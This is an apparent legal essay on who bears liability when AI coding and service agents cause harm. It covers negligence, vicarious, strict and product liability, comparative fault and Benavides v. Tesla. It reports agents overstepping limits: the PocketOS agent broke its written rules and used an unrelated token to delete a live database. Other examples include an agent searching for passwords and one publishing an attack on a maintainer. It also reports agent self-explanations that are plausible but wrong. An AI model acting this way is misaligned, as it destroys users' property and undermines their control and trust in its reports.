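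Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency. He objects to describing AI systems as rogue actors. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", Brinsa reports. He argued that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

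As Brinsa notes, these remarks are not law. Ferguson was talking mainly about AI companies and the FTC's enforcement powers, so his remarks have little bearing on a freelancer whom a client sues for negligence. His account of the audit trails also doesn't fit PocketOS, where the agent reportedly broke its written rules. His objection to the language still holds in negligence law, because a user can be careless by giving an agent too much access even if the agent then does something the user forbade.

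A superseding cause is normally an independent act by a person or an outside event such as a storm. An agent is neither when the user started it and left the credentials it acts through within its reach. Even if a court treated the agent's choice as independent, the user would still have to show that the harm was outside the risks that made the user's conduct careless. The risk that an agent won't follow instructions is one of the main reasons to limit its access, so the defence would fail for an ordinary deletion. In California, AB 316 already bars this as a standalone defence.

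The defence is most likely to succeed when the harm differs in kind from the harm the user risked. For example, a hobbyist might carelessly let an agent sort family photographs without a backup, and the agent might exploit a previously unknown software flaw to shut down a hospital's computers. The hobbyist could reasonably argue that the carelessness put only the photographs at risk. That argument is becoming less convincing as intrusions by models under test attract publicity, especially if the user is a company that tests powerful agents.

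A vendor's mistake may also contribute to a loss without displacing the user's responsibility. The blog post reports a bug in which the bypass flag silently overrode Claude Code's plan mode, which is supposed to let the agent read and plan but not act. A user who combined the two settings might have believed the agent couldn't change anything. If the agent then deleted a client's files, both the defect and the user's choice of the flag could be but-for causes. A loss can have several such causes, and more than one party can be liable for it.

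### The logs a claimant needs

Most of these arguments depend on records that the user or vendor controls. A third party usually has to request those records through discovery (the American process for obtaining evidence from an opponent) or disclosure (its English equivalent).

| What the claimant needs to establish | Useful records |
|---|---|
| What the user asked for | The request and any standing instructions |
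| Which protections were running | The start command, settings files, and versions of the program and model |
| What the agent could reach | Sandbox rules, network rules and available credentials |
| What it did | The full text of each command, with its output and time |
| Whether a person approved it | Each prompt displayed and the user's answer |
| Whether an outsider planted instructions | The documents and web pages that the agent read |
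| What data left | Network logs and the receiving service's records |

Wolak's report shows that output alone isn't enough, because without the command an expert cannot say what a prompt would have displayed. The Cursor user had better records, because Cursor's conversation database contained the exact command and about 95 KB of output. The database recorded that the user had accepted an earlier file deletion, but it recorded no user decision for the accidental one. A lawyer who requested only the separate table of files deleted by AI would have found no trace of the accident, because that table tracked only one deletion tool and only inside certain project folders.

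Explanations written by the model need checking against these records because they can be plausible but wrong. The PocketOS agent wrote a confession, and the Cursor agent's internal reasoning gave a problem with quotation marks as the cause. Claude's diagnosis of the Mac deletion, which Willison (2025) quoted, is more useful because it pointed to a command in the log that anyone could read. An expert can run such a command on a disposable machine to confirm its effect. Rerunning the whole task is less reliable because the model may choose a different command each time.

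In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's comment that "audit trails tell the real story" to become a practical standard for companies. They would need unalterable logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits were enforced. No FTC rule yet requires this, and a hobbyist is unlikely to keep such records. Even a careful user can lose ordinary logs if the agent deletes the directory that contains them.

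The user's conduct after the accident can matter too. The Cursor user reinstalled Windows about an hour after noticing the damage, but backed up Cursor's data first. Someone who had destroyed a client's files and expected a lawsuit would also need to back up that data before reinstalling. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act if electronic evidence for expected litigation is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence can't be replaced. The judge can tell the jury to presume the lost evidence was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

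A claimant may still have an argument on causation if the user kept no logs. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. Nobody saw what happened. California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A claimant could argue that a company that left an agent unsupervised and unlogged likewise removed the evidence of whether a precaution would have prevented the harm. The argument would be much weaker against a hobbyist, or against any user who had no safety obligation to keep a log.

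## Liability for an agent's acts without proof of carelessness

A user who takes every precaution the law requires is not negligent, even if the agent does serious harm. In the freelance programmer example, which uses illustrative figures, the client would still bear an expected loss of $100 a year with a sandbox in place.

In October 2026, Hawthorne questioned whether negligence law is adequate for risks of this kind. The case for another rule is stronger when the risk that remains despite reasonable care is large and falls on people who gained nothing from the activity. The existence of some remaining risk is not enough, since careful drivers also kill people and courts still ask whether they drove badly.

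Judges usually arrive at a rule of liability without proof of carelessness by analogy. They could treat an AI agent as a tool, an employee, a dangerous animal or activity, or a product. Under some of these analogies, a careful user could still be liable.

### A tool

The user of a tool is liable only for their own fault. In *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, Shrestha gives the example of a driver who hits another car while speeding and cannot blame the manufacturer.

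Under current law, people who use agents are probably liable only for their own fault. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying AI legal personhood. Limiting liability to the user's own fault also keeps attention on decisions that a person made, such as which credentials to leave accessible to the agent.

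Unlike an ordinary tool, an agent chooses its own next step. Shrestha thinks the rules for machines suit AI that carries out programmed tasks but fit badly once a system learns and acts on its own judgment. In those cases, Shrestha would have courts weigh whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on the decision, and hold one, both or neither liable. This test would be hard to apply to a coding agent, because both the vendor's training and the user's instructions influence every command.

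### An employee

Under *respondeat superior*, the main American form of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's tort (a civil wrong, such as negligence or defamation) even if the employer was careful. This rule applies only if the employer has the right to control how the employee works and the employee committed the tort within the scope of the job. For example, an employer is liable if a driver carelessly hits someone while making deliveries, but usually not if the driver was on a "frolic", a trip for purely personal reasons.

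The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, argues for extending this rule. He reasons that a company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their mistakes, so it should not escape liability by using AI instead.

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) gives the fuller legal case. Someone who entrusts risky work to a subordinate (the principal) should in fairness answer for the harm, and can usually absorb or insure the cost more easily than the subordinate. Liability also gives the principal a reason to choose and monitor the subordinate carefully. Finally, vicarious liability protects victims when an employee cannot pay, as is always the case with an AI agent.

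Lior would drop the exception for frolics, reasoning that AI agents exist only to perform the functions people gave them, so even a misaligned act stays within the principal's responsibility. Yao instead compares an agent's autonomous drift to an employee's frolic or detour. Lior's rule would make the user whose agent published an attack on a software maintainer responsible for the post, however far it strayed from the task. Under Yao's comparison, that user could argue that the post fell outside the agent's job.

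Lior treats whoever can best influence the agent through monitoring, supervision and guidance as the principal, and this is not always the user. Early in a technology's life, it will often be the developer. As use spreads, it becomes more likely to be the operator or owner. A company that sets permissions for hundreds of agents fits the description of a principal better than a hobbyist who typed one instruction. If several people share control, Lior would make each of them liable for the whole loss.

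Vicarious liability makes one party responsible for a wrong that another committed. The main legal obstacle to applying it to people who run AI agents is that an agent has no legal duties to breach, so it may not have committed a tort. English law has the same difficulty, since the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement started from the premise that AI has no legal personality, according to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*.

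A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable. That test would excuse some accidents. For example, a competent engineer might have written the command whose nested quotation marks made Windows delete a whole drive, and an employer is not liable for an employee's reasonable mistake. Without such a test, and with no exception for frolics, a user would be liable for more of an agent's acts than an employer is for an employee's.

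English law offers a narrower basis for such liability in duties that a person cannot discharge by hiring someone else. In *Woodland v Essex* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a school owed a pupil such a duty during swimming lessons given by a contractor. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Taskforce's final statement discusses how these duties apply to AI. A school that let an agent supervise pupils would probably not avoid liability by proving that it had bought a reputable product.

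### Kolt's use of agency law

Agency law governs relationships in which one person acts for another. It can help analyse AI agents even if they cannot be agents in the legal sense, which requires both sides to agree to the relationship. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) combines agency law with the economics of delegation.

Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within months. The instruction does not specify which methods the agent may use, when it must report back or whether it may delegate to other agents. Agency law has long dealt with these problems between people, under headings such as authority, loyalty and delegation. It also deals with information asymmetry, where the person doing the work knows more about it than the person who ordered it.

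Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with AI agents, whose decisions are hard to interpret and whose speed and scale exceed what people can supervise. This weakens part of Lior's argument, because a user who cannot monitor an agent effectively will not do it better under threat of liability, though the user could still decide not to delegate the task. It does not affect the argument that victims need someone who can pay.

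Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to support liability. Desai and Riedl also use agency law to find the problems, then ask how computer science can solve them (*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2026). Neither approach requires a court to call the AI an employee.

### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang think vicarious liability fits badly because an AI lacks legal status and its user often lacks real control. They would keep fault as the basis of liability and change how courts find it. Their proposal, Operational Agency, uses three observable features of a system as evidence about the people behind it:

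- Goal-directedness stands in for intent.
- Predictive processing stands in for foresight.
- Safety architecture stands in for the standard of care.

A court would then draw a graph of how people, organisations and AI systems contributed to the harm, and use it to divide blame among developers, deployers and users.

The PocketOS deletion shows how this might work. The agent kept pursuing its task after a credential error, which is evidence of goal-directedness. An expert could examine whether it had information suggesting that the volume held live data. The safety architecture consisted of written rules, a token with permission to delete the volume, and a cloud platform that did not ask for confirmation. Different parties had chosen or supplied these components, and the graph would link each one to the party responsible.

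The method helps organise evidence, but it reveals more about some parties than others. How strongly a model pursues goals mainly reflects the vendor's training. Information inside the model is poor evidence of what a user could have foreseen, unless the agent displayed it. The safety architecture is the most useful evidence about the user because it includes the permissions and credentials they chose. Since the method is used to identify human fault, it should help a careful user.

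A companion article, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), goes further. Where human and machine contributions are too entangled to separate, it proposes replacing the search for causes with strict or no-fault compensation schemes for particular industries or enterprises. A legislature would probably have to create these schemes.

### Dangerous animals and activities

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful they were. The *Restatement (Third)* on physical and emotional harm applies this rule to the owner of a wild animal. The owner of an ordinary animal is strictly liable only for physical harm that results from a dangerous tendency abnormal for that kind of animal, and only if they knew or had reason to know of the tendency.

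The comparison with animals is appealing because, like agents, they act unpredictably and cannot be sued. A user who keeps running an agent after it has searched for other people's passwords is like the owner of a dog that has bitten someone. But the password search may not be abnormal for that kind of agent, since other copies of the same model probably share the tendency. A court would then have to decide whether to treat the whole class of agents like wild animals, such as wolves, or like domestic animals, such as dogs. A user who ignored the password search was probably careless anyway, so the claimant might not need strict liability.

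Strict liability also covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. Under Section 20 of the *Restatement*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would extend strict liability to AI and might hold the hosting provider and the model's user liable together. Porcaro argues that safeguards against misbehaviour will always be imperfect, and that strict liability would spare juries from deciding what careful AI development looks like.

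The law professor Gabriel Weil gives another reason for liability without proof of carelessness in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but rarely whether the trip was worth its risk to others. In a negligence case over an agent, a court would similarly focus on the agent's settings and seldom ask whether anyone should have delegated the task at all.

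These arguments suit companies that train or test powerful models better than ordinary users. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally required a risk of physical harm, whereas most agent accidents involve data or money. The common-use condition is another obstacle because many businesses now use agents for routine programming. English law is also restrictive, since the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) covers only exceptionally dangerous things that escape from the defendant's land and does not compensate personal injury.

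Current reform proposals also focus on developers. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. The bill includes a finding that developers use contracts to pass liability to businesses with little ability to test the models. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) also proposes changes aimed at AI companies.

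### A product

Under product liability, the claimant sues the maker or seller instead of the user. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and the maker is liable for it even if it took all possible care. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A product can also be defective because its warnings were inadequate. The defect must have injured someone or damaged property other than the product itself.

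The vendor chose the model's training, the default permissions and the automatic checker, so it can often fix a problem for every user at once. When an agent disobeys its user, the defect is usually in the design rather than the manufacturing, because every user of the same version normally has the same model. The claimant then has to identify a better design, which involves much the same comparison of costs and risks as a negligence claim.

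Many American courts have refused to treat software as a product, reasoning that it supplies information and ideas. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim over a chatbot proceed, distinguishing the chatbot's design from the content of its messages. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that the decision will help much with agents that lack a chatbot's human-like features. But an agent that wipes a disk is not supplying information, so the reason for refusing to call it a product seems weaker than in *Garcia*.

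EU law is clearer. A directive adopted in 2024 expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, damage to most non-business property and the destruction of data that the victim did not use professionally. If a defective agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could therefore have a claim under the directive against the agent's maker, but a company that lost its customer database could not. In England, the Taskforce expects developers' liability to become more likely as systems need less human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

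### What AB 316 bars and leaves open

California's AB 316 is compatible with all of these rules because it creates no new grounds for a lawsuit. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The statute makes no exception for individuals or hobbyists.

The statute preserves other affirmative defences, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence of the comparative fault of any other person or entity. A user can therefore show that they tested the agent, limited its access and had no reason to expect what it did. They can also argue that the vendor was at fault. They probably cannot ask a jury to assign part of the fault to the agent, since it is not a legal person.

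The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI behaved. The legislature clarified the bill in September 2025, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). The wording is still awkward, because the claimant usually has to prove causation and foreseeability, which are not normally affirmative defences. A defendant might also try to revive the barred argument by calling the agent's decision a superseding cause. Courts will have to distinguish evidence that nobody could have foreseen an event from a claim that the agent alone was responsible.

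The statute may change few results. The committee found no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy argument. Its example of an attempt was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline defended a customer's claim before a British Columbia tribunal by arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The decision is not an example of strict liability, because the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

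### One message under four rules

Suppose a heating company runs an agent in a sandbox that blocks everything except the company's text-message line, which the agent needs to arrange repairs. The company has told the agent to pass safety questions to staff, tested it thoroughly and reviewed its messages every week without finding a problem. One evening a customer asks about a carbon monoxide alarm. The agent replies that the battery is probably low and the customer can wait for the next appointment. Carbon monoxide then injures the customer. Assume a jury finds that the company took reasonable care.

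| Agent treated as | Is the company liable? | Is the vendor liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | No | Only if the vendor was careless |
| Employee | Yes, if a human who sent the text would have been negligent | Possibly, if it shared control |
| Dangerous animal or activity | Only if the court puts the agent in one of those categories | Possibly, on Porcaro's proposal |
| Product | Not as a mere user | Yes, if a defect caused the injury |

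The sandbox does not help because the harmful message went through a channel that the work required. The employee rule makes the largest difference to the company. A receptionist who dismissed a carbon monoxide alarm would almost certainly have been negligent, and answering customers was part of the job, so the company would be liable despite its careful testing.

Strict liability for a dangerous activity is unlikely, because texting customers about repairs is an everyday activity. The animal rule would apply only if the company had known that its agent tended to give dangerous advice, and the company had found no such tendency in its weekly reviews.

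Under the product rule, the customer might argue that the vendor should have built in a block on gas-safety advice. The vendor would reply that the heating company knew its own business and could more easily have added one. In the United States the vendor could also argue that the message was information, so the customer would have to rely on the distinction in *Garcia*.

Ramakrishnan proposes a compromise between negligence and strict liability. A claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safe performance. The proposal concerns developers. If a court extended it to users, the heating company could still defend itself with its test results and weekly reviews.

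The choice of rule matters much less if the message only costs someone money. If the agent wrongly tells a café that its repair has moved to next week, and the café closes for a day, strict liability and product liability generally do not cover the loss. The employee rule would not help either if the café could not have sued a human receptionist in negligence for the same mistake. The café would probably have to rely on its contract with the heating company.

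A false accusation would be different, because defamation law protects reputation directly. If the agent texted a customer's landlord that the customer had tampered with a gas meter, the company could be liable under the employee rule if a reasonable receptionist would have checked the statement first. If the court instead treated the agent as a tool, an American claimant would generally have to prove that the company itself had been careless about the truth.

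## Contributory and comparative fault when the user is harmed

The person an agent harms most is often its own user, who then seeks compensation from someone else. Like any other claimant, the user has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. But the user's own choices, such as leaving a powerful credential where the agent could find it, can reduce or defeat the claim. If a jury assigned 60% of the fault to the user, the user would recover 40% of their loss in California and nothing in Texas.

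### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted its live database. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch in the staging environment when it used a token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud host, Railway.

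PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The token could also delete volumes, which Crane says nobody at the company knew. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume also deleted them, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

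*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters and restored the database within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained, but Railway said the customer had all its data back. The report of a gap may repeat Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery.

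Crane had complained that every Railway token carried full authority. In the Railway blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied that customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work needed. Cursor and Anthropic had made no public statement when The Deep Dive published its report.

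Crane does not mention whether anyone at PocketOS had turned off approval prompts. An October 2025 version of Cursor's *Agent Security* states that terminal commands need approval by default and that users who "accept the risk" may turn this off. If that default still applied in April, somebody had either changed the setting or approved the command, and a jury would want to know which.

### What each party could have done

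| Party | Precautions open to it | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Keep the token away from the agent or use a narrower one; keep a recent backup with another provider; require approval for commands that reach outside services | It had written rules against destructive commands, and Railway's token page gave no warning |
| Cursor | Stop requests that delete live data with a check outside the model | It asks for approval of terminal commands by default |
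| Railway | Delay deletions; show what each token can do; store backups outside the volume | The request carried a valid token, and the documentation disclosed that deletion was permanent |
| Anthropic | Train the model to stop and ask after a credential error | It controlled neither the token nor the storage |

Railway looks most open to blame for deleting volumes immediately when the request came through its API, the channel that programs use. Customers who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway extended that delay to the API within days. American evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using a later repair to prove negligence, but PocketOS wouldn't need the repair as evidence, because the dashboard's existing delay showed that one was practical.

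Another customer had lost a database through the same request on April 13, according to a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, as the API documentation stated. PocketOS could use the thread to argue that Railway knew of the danger, depending on when staff read it, while Railway could use the reply to show that it had publicly documented the danger.

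The chief executive described the cause as a "rogue customer AI", which hints at another defence. If the law treated an agent as its user's employee, a user who sued the cloud host would be held responsible for the agent's carelessness, just as the user would be if a third party sued. Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)* on apportionment of liability, a claimant bears another person's negligence whenever the claimant would have been liable for it as a defendant. The argument is much weaker for Cursor and Anthropic, because they sold the agent's behaviour.

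Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted a lawyer, but there is no public sign of a lawsuit or settlement. Now that the data has been recovered, the remaining loss is a weekend of disruption and whatever PocketOS owes its own customers. Liability caps in the vendors' terms may block much of a claim for these losses before anyone compares fault.

The loss is also financial, so PocketOS would probably have to sue Railway in contract. American courts generally don't reduce contract damages for the claimant's carelessness. They ask whether the other side broke its promise and whether the claimant took reasonable steps to limit the loss afterwards, as Crane apparently did. Comparative fault matters for users who can bring a negligence or product liability claim, for example because the agent damaged equipment or caused an injury.

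### How American states treat a careless claimant

Contributory negligence is the oldest rule and the harshest. In the English case of *Butterfield v Forrester* (1809), a man riding fast hit a pole that the defendant had left across part of a road. He recovered nothing because he would have seen the pole if he had taken ordinary care. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still apply the rule in this form, as does the District of Columbia for most claims. Where it applies, a user who was 5% at fault recovers nothing from the vendor, even if the vendor was responsible for the rest.

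Courts in those places soften the rule when the defendant had the last clear chance to avoid the harm. The doctrine comes from *Davies v Mann* (1842), in which a wagon driver ran over a donkey that its owner had left tied up in a road. The owner recovered because the driver could still have avoided the donkey. A user in PocketOS's position would struggle to use this exception, because no one at the cloud host saw the request before the system executed it.

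Most states now use comparative fault. Under the pure version, which California's Supreme Court adopted in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), a claimant who is 90% at fault still recovers 10% of their damages. About a dozen states have a pure rule, while a larger group has a modified rule, which reduces damages in the same way up to a threshold and then bars the claim. Some of these states, including Georgia, bar a claimant whose share of fault is 50% or more, while others, including Texas, do so only if the share is above 50%.

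Suppose an agent causes a $100,000 loss for which negligence law would compensate the user, and a jury divides the fault among the user, the vendor of the agent tool and the cloud host. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates of anyone's fault at PocketOS.

| User / vendor / host | Contributory negligence | Pure comparative fault | Modified, bar at 50% | Modified, bar above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
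| 60% / 25% / 15% | $0 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | $0 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 40% / 35% / 25% | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

In the first row, the $40,000 under the pure rule is $25,000 from the vendor and $15,000 from the host, if each pays only its own share. The two modified rules differ only when the user's share is exactly 50%. That case matters because an even split is a natural answer for jurors who think both sides were careless and can't say who was worse.

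The table assumes that the court compares the user's fault with everyone else's combined, which is the usual approach. In negligence cases, Wisconsin compares the user's fault with each defendant's separately. A Wisconsin user with 40% of the fault would recover nothing in the third row, since neither the vendor's 35% nor the host's 25% reaches 40%. This rule disadvantages users of agents, because responsibility for an agent is often spread across a tool company, a model company and a host.

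There is no formula for setting the percentages. Under Section 8 of the same *Restatement*, jurors should consider how each person's conduct created the risk, including what they knew and intended, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. A user who knew that a token could delete the database should bear a larger share than one who was misled by a confusing token page. Under a modified rule, a small change in the percentage can decide the whole claim. The user in a Texas court recovers $50,000 if found 50% at fault, but nothing at 51%.

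### England and the European Union

English law has no fixed percentage of fault that bars a claim. Under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, a court reduces the damages by what it thinks just and equitable given the claimant's share of responsibility. An English user with 60% of the fault for a £100,000 loss would recover £40,000. If the vendor and the host caused the same damage, the user could usually collect the full £40,000 from either one, which would then have to seek a contribution from the other.

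*Jackson v Murray* (2015), a Scottish case under the same Act, shows how unstable these percentages are. A 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus into the path of a car going too fast. The trial judge put her share of the blame at 90%, the appeal court at 70% and a divided Supreme Court at 50%. Each appeal increased her damages, but in Texas she could have recovered damages only at the 50% figure.

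English courts can also reduce damages when the claimant failed to take a precaution that would have limited the harm but not prevented the accident. Keeping a backup is a precaution of this kind. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), a careful driver who wasn't wearing a seat belt was injured in a collision caused entirely by the other driver. The Court of Appeal suggested a reduction of 25% where a belt would have prevented the injuries altogether and 15% where it would have made them much less severe. It kept the reductions modest because the other driver had caused the crash.

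A user without a backup could argue for similar treatment if a defective agent wiped the data. The vendor would answer that a backup, unlike a seat belt, can restore nearly everything. That is a fair reason for a larger reduction in damages. It doesn't help a vendor whose product made the user believe a backup existed.

Courts can also reduce contract damages under the 1945 Act, but only where the defendant's contractual duty matches a duty of care it would have owed in negligence anyway (*Vesta v Butcher*, 1988). If a host promised only to take reasonable care of a customer's data, the customer's failure to keep a backup could reduce the damages, but the customer's carelessness would not reduce them if the host flatly promised a daily off-site copy and made none.

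In the EU, Article 13 of the new Product Liability Directive lets a court reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The article sets no percentage and leaves the method to national law. A recital gives the example of someone who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm. A third party's fault, however, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

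Under this rule, suing over a defective agent that destroyed $100,000 worth of a family's personal data could leave the vendor owing $40,000, if fault were divided as in the first row and a national court deducted the family's 60%. The vendor would owe that whole amount and would have to pursue the cloud host for its share. PocketOS could not have used the directive, because it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026 and excludes data used professionally.

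### *Benavides v. Tesla*

No court appears to have divided fault between an agent's user and its vendor. The closest decided case concerns a driver who relied on Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped (Insurance Journal, 2026). He hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla.

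The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists these safeguards but disputes that Tesla needed them. Tesla blamed only the driver, McGee, who had been overriding the system by pressing the accelerator.

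In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) put its share at $42.3 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the victims before the trial.

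Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which appears not to have ruled yet. Tesla argues that Florida law caps the punitive award at three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce it to about $127 million. Tesla's argument that McGee was the sole cause matters much more for agents, because if a court accepted it, there would be no fault to divide. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March, Electrek reports.

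The verdict shows that a jury can blame a vendor for failing to guard against a user who was plainly careless. It is weaker support for a user who wants compensation, because the claimants were bystanders with no share of the fault. If McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla himself, his 67% share of the fault would have limited him to a third of his losses under the pure comparative fault rule that Florida had at the time of the crash. Florida changed its law in 2023 to bar claimants who are more than 50% at fault, so a driver with the same share of fault in a crash today would recover nothing.

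A case with the user as claimant nearly reached a jury this year. Genesis Mendoza died in February 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck on a California highway at about 70 miles per hour. His brother, a passenger, was seriously injured. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Tesla settled on confidential terms in September. The judge had earlier allowed a claim that Tesla's statements about Autopilot misled buyers. Because the case settled, no court decided how much of the blame belonged to the driver.

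The comparison with agents is weak in other ways. Both crashes involved bodily injury, so the economic loss rule did not apply, and a car is undoubtedly a product. The bystanders in *Benavides* had no contract with Tesla, whereas a user has usually accepted the vendor's terms. McGee had his foot on the accelerator at the moment of impact, but a user whose agent deletes a database in nine seconds may have done nothing careless that day, and the dispute will be about a token somebody saved months earlier.

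### Should vendors expect inattentive users?

A user accused of clicking "approve" without reading can reply that the vendor knew people would do this, and vendors have good evidence that they do. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only about 5% refused a clearly dangerous command after 50 or more prompts. It is hard to call a user exceptionally careless for doing what about 95% of the testers did.

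Some courts have ignored the claimant's carelessness entirely. In *Bexiga v. Havir* (1972), a young worker's hand was crushed in a punch press that had no guard. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let the manufacturer plead contributory negligence, because the purpose of a guard is to prevent that kind of slip. The House of Lords had taken a milder view in *Caswell v Powell Duffryn* (1940), holding that judges should allow for fatigue, noise and the loss of attention that comes from repeating the same operation all day. Approving an agent's commands is similarly repetitive.

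In its brief for Tesla, the Chamber of Commerce argues the opposite, that manufacturers don't have to build foolproof products and that a reasonably safe car does not become unsafe because the most reckless drivers can misuse it. It also warns that a company that adds one safety feature will face liability for leaving out others, and that extra features have drawbacks. For instance, automatic braking for objects beside the road can make a car stop unnecessarily.

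The point about costs also applies to agents, because a checker that blocks too many legitimate commands gives users a reason to turn it off. The point about reckless drivers applies poorly, since approving a prompt by reflex is ordinary behaviour. A vendor that relies on prompts as its main safeguard has designed for users who are more attentive than most of its customers.

Marketing can strengthen the user's reply, because a user who relied on an advertised safeguard has a better excuse than one who ignored a warning. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* reports that the court's opinion before the *Benavides* trial mentioned a 2016 Tesla commercial telling viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Crane similarly complains that Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails"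 that could stop commands from altering or destroying live systems.

Even a successful reply usually leaves the user with some of the fault. The jury in *Benavides* heard that Tesla should have monitored its drivers, but still put two thirds of the blame on the driver who looked away. *Bexiga* also fits most agent users poorly, because they choose their own settings and can stop work when they are tired, while a factory worker has little choice about the machine.

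The reply works best for a momentary lapse. It is less convincing for a user who deliberately turned the prompts off, though the objection is weaker if the vendor made that the default. It hardly works for a live database key left in a project folder, or for a company that went three months without an independent backup, because avoiding those mistakes doesn't require staying alert through an afternoon of prompts. PocketOS's best answer on the key is that Railway never made clear what the key could do, but that is a complaint about the token page and doesn't depend on anyone at PocketOS having been inattentive.

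## Assumption of risk

Assumption of risk, the knowing and voluntary acceptance of a danger, can occur without carelessness, and vice versa. PocketOS may have been careless with its token, but if nobody there knew that the token could delete volumes, the company can hardly have accepted that risk. A programmer who runs an agent without restrictions on a spare laptop with nothing valuable on it accepts that the agent may wipe the disk, but isn't careless.

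Vendors have good reason to plead the defence, because it sometimes defeats the whole claim even in states where carelessness only reduces the damages.

### Inherent risks and wrongly created risks

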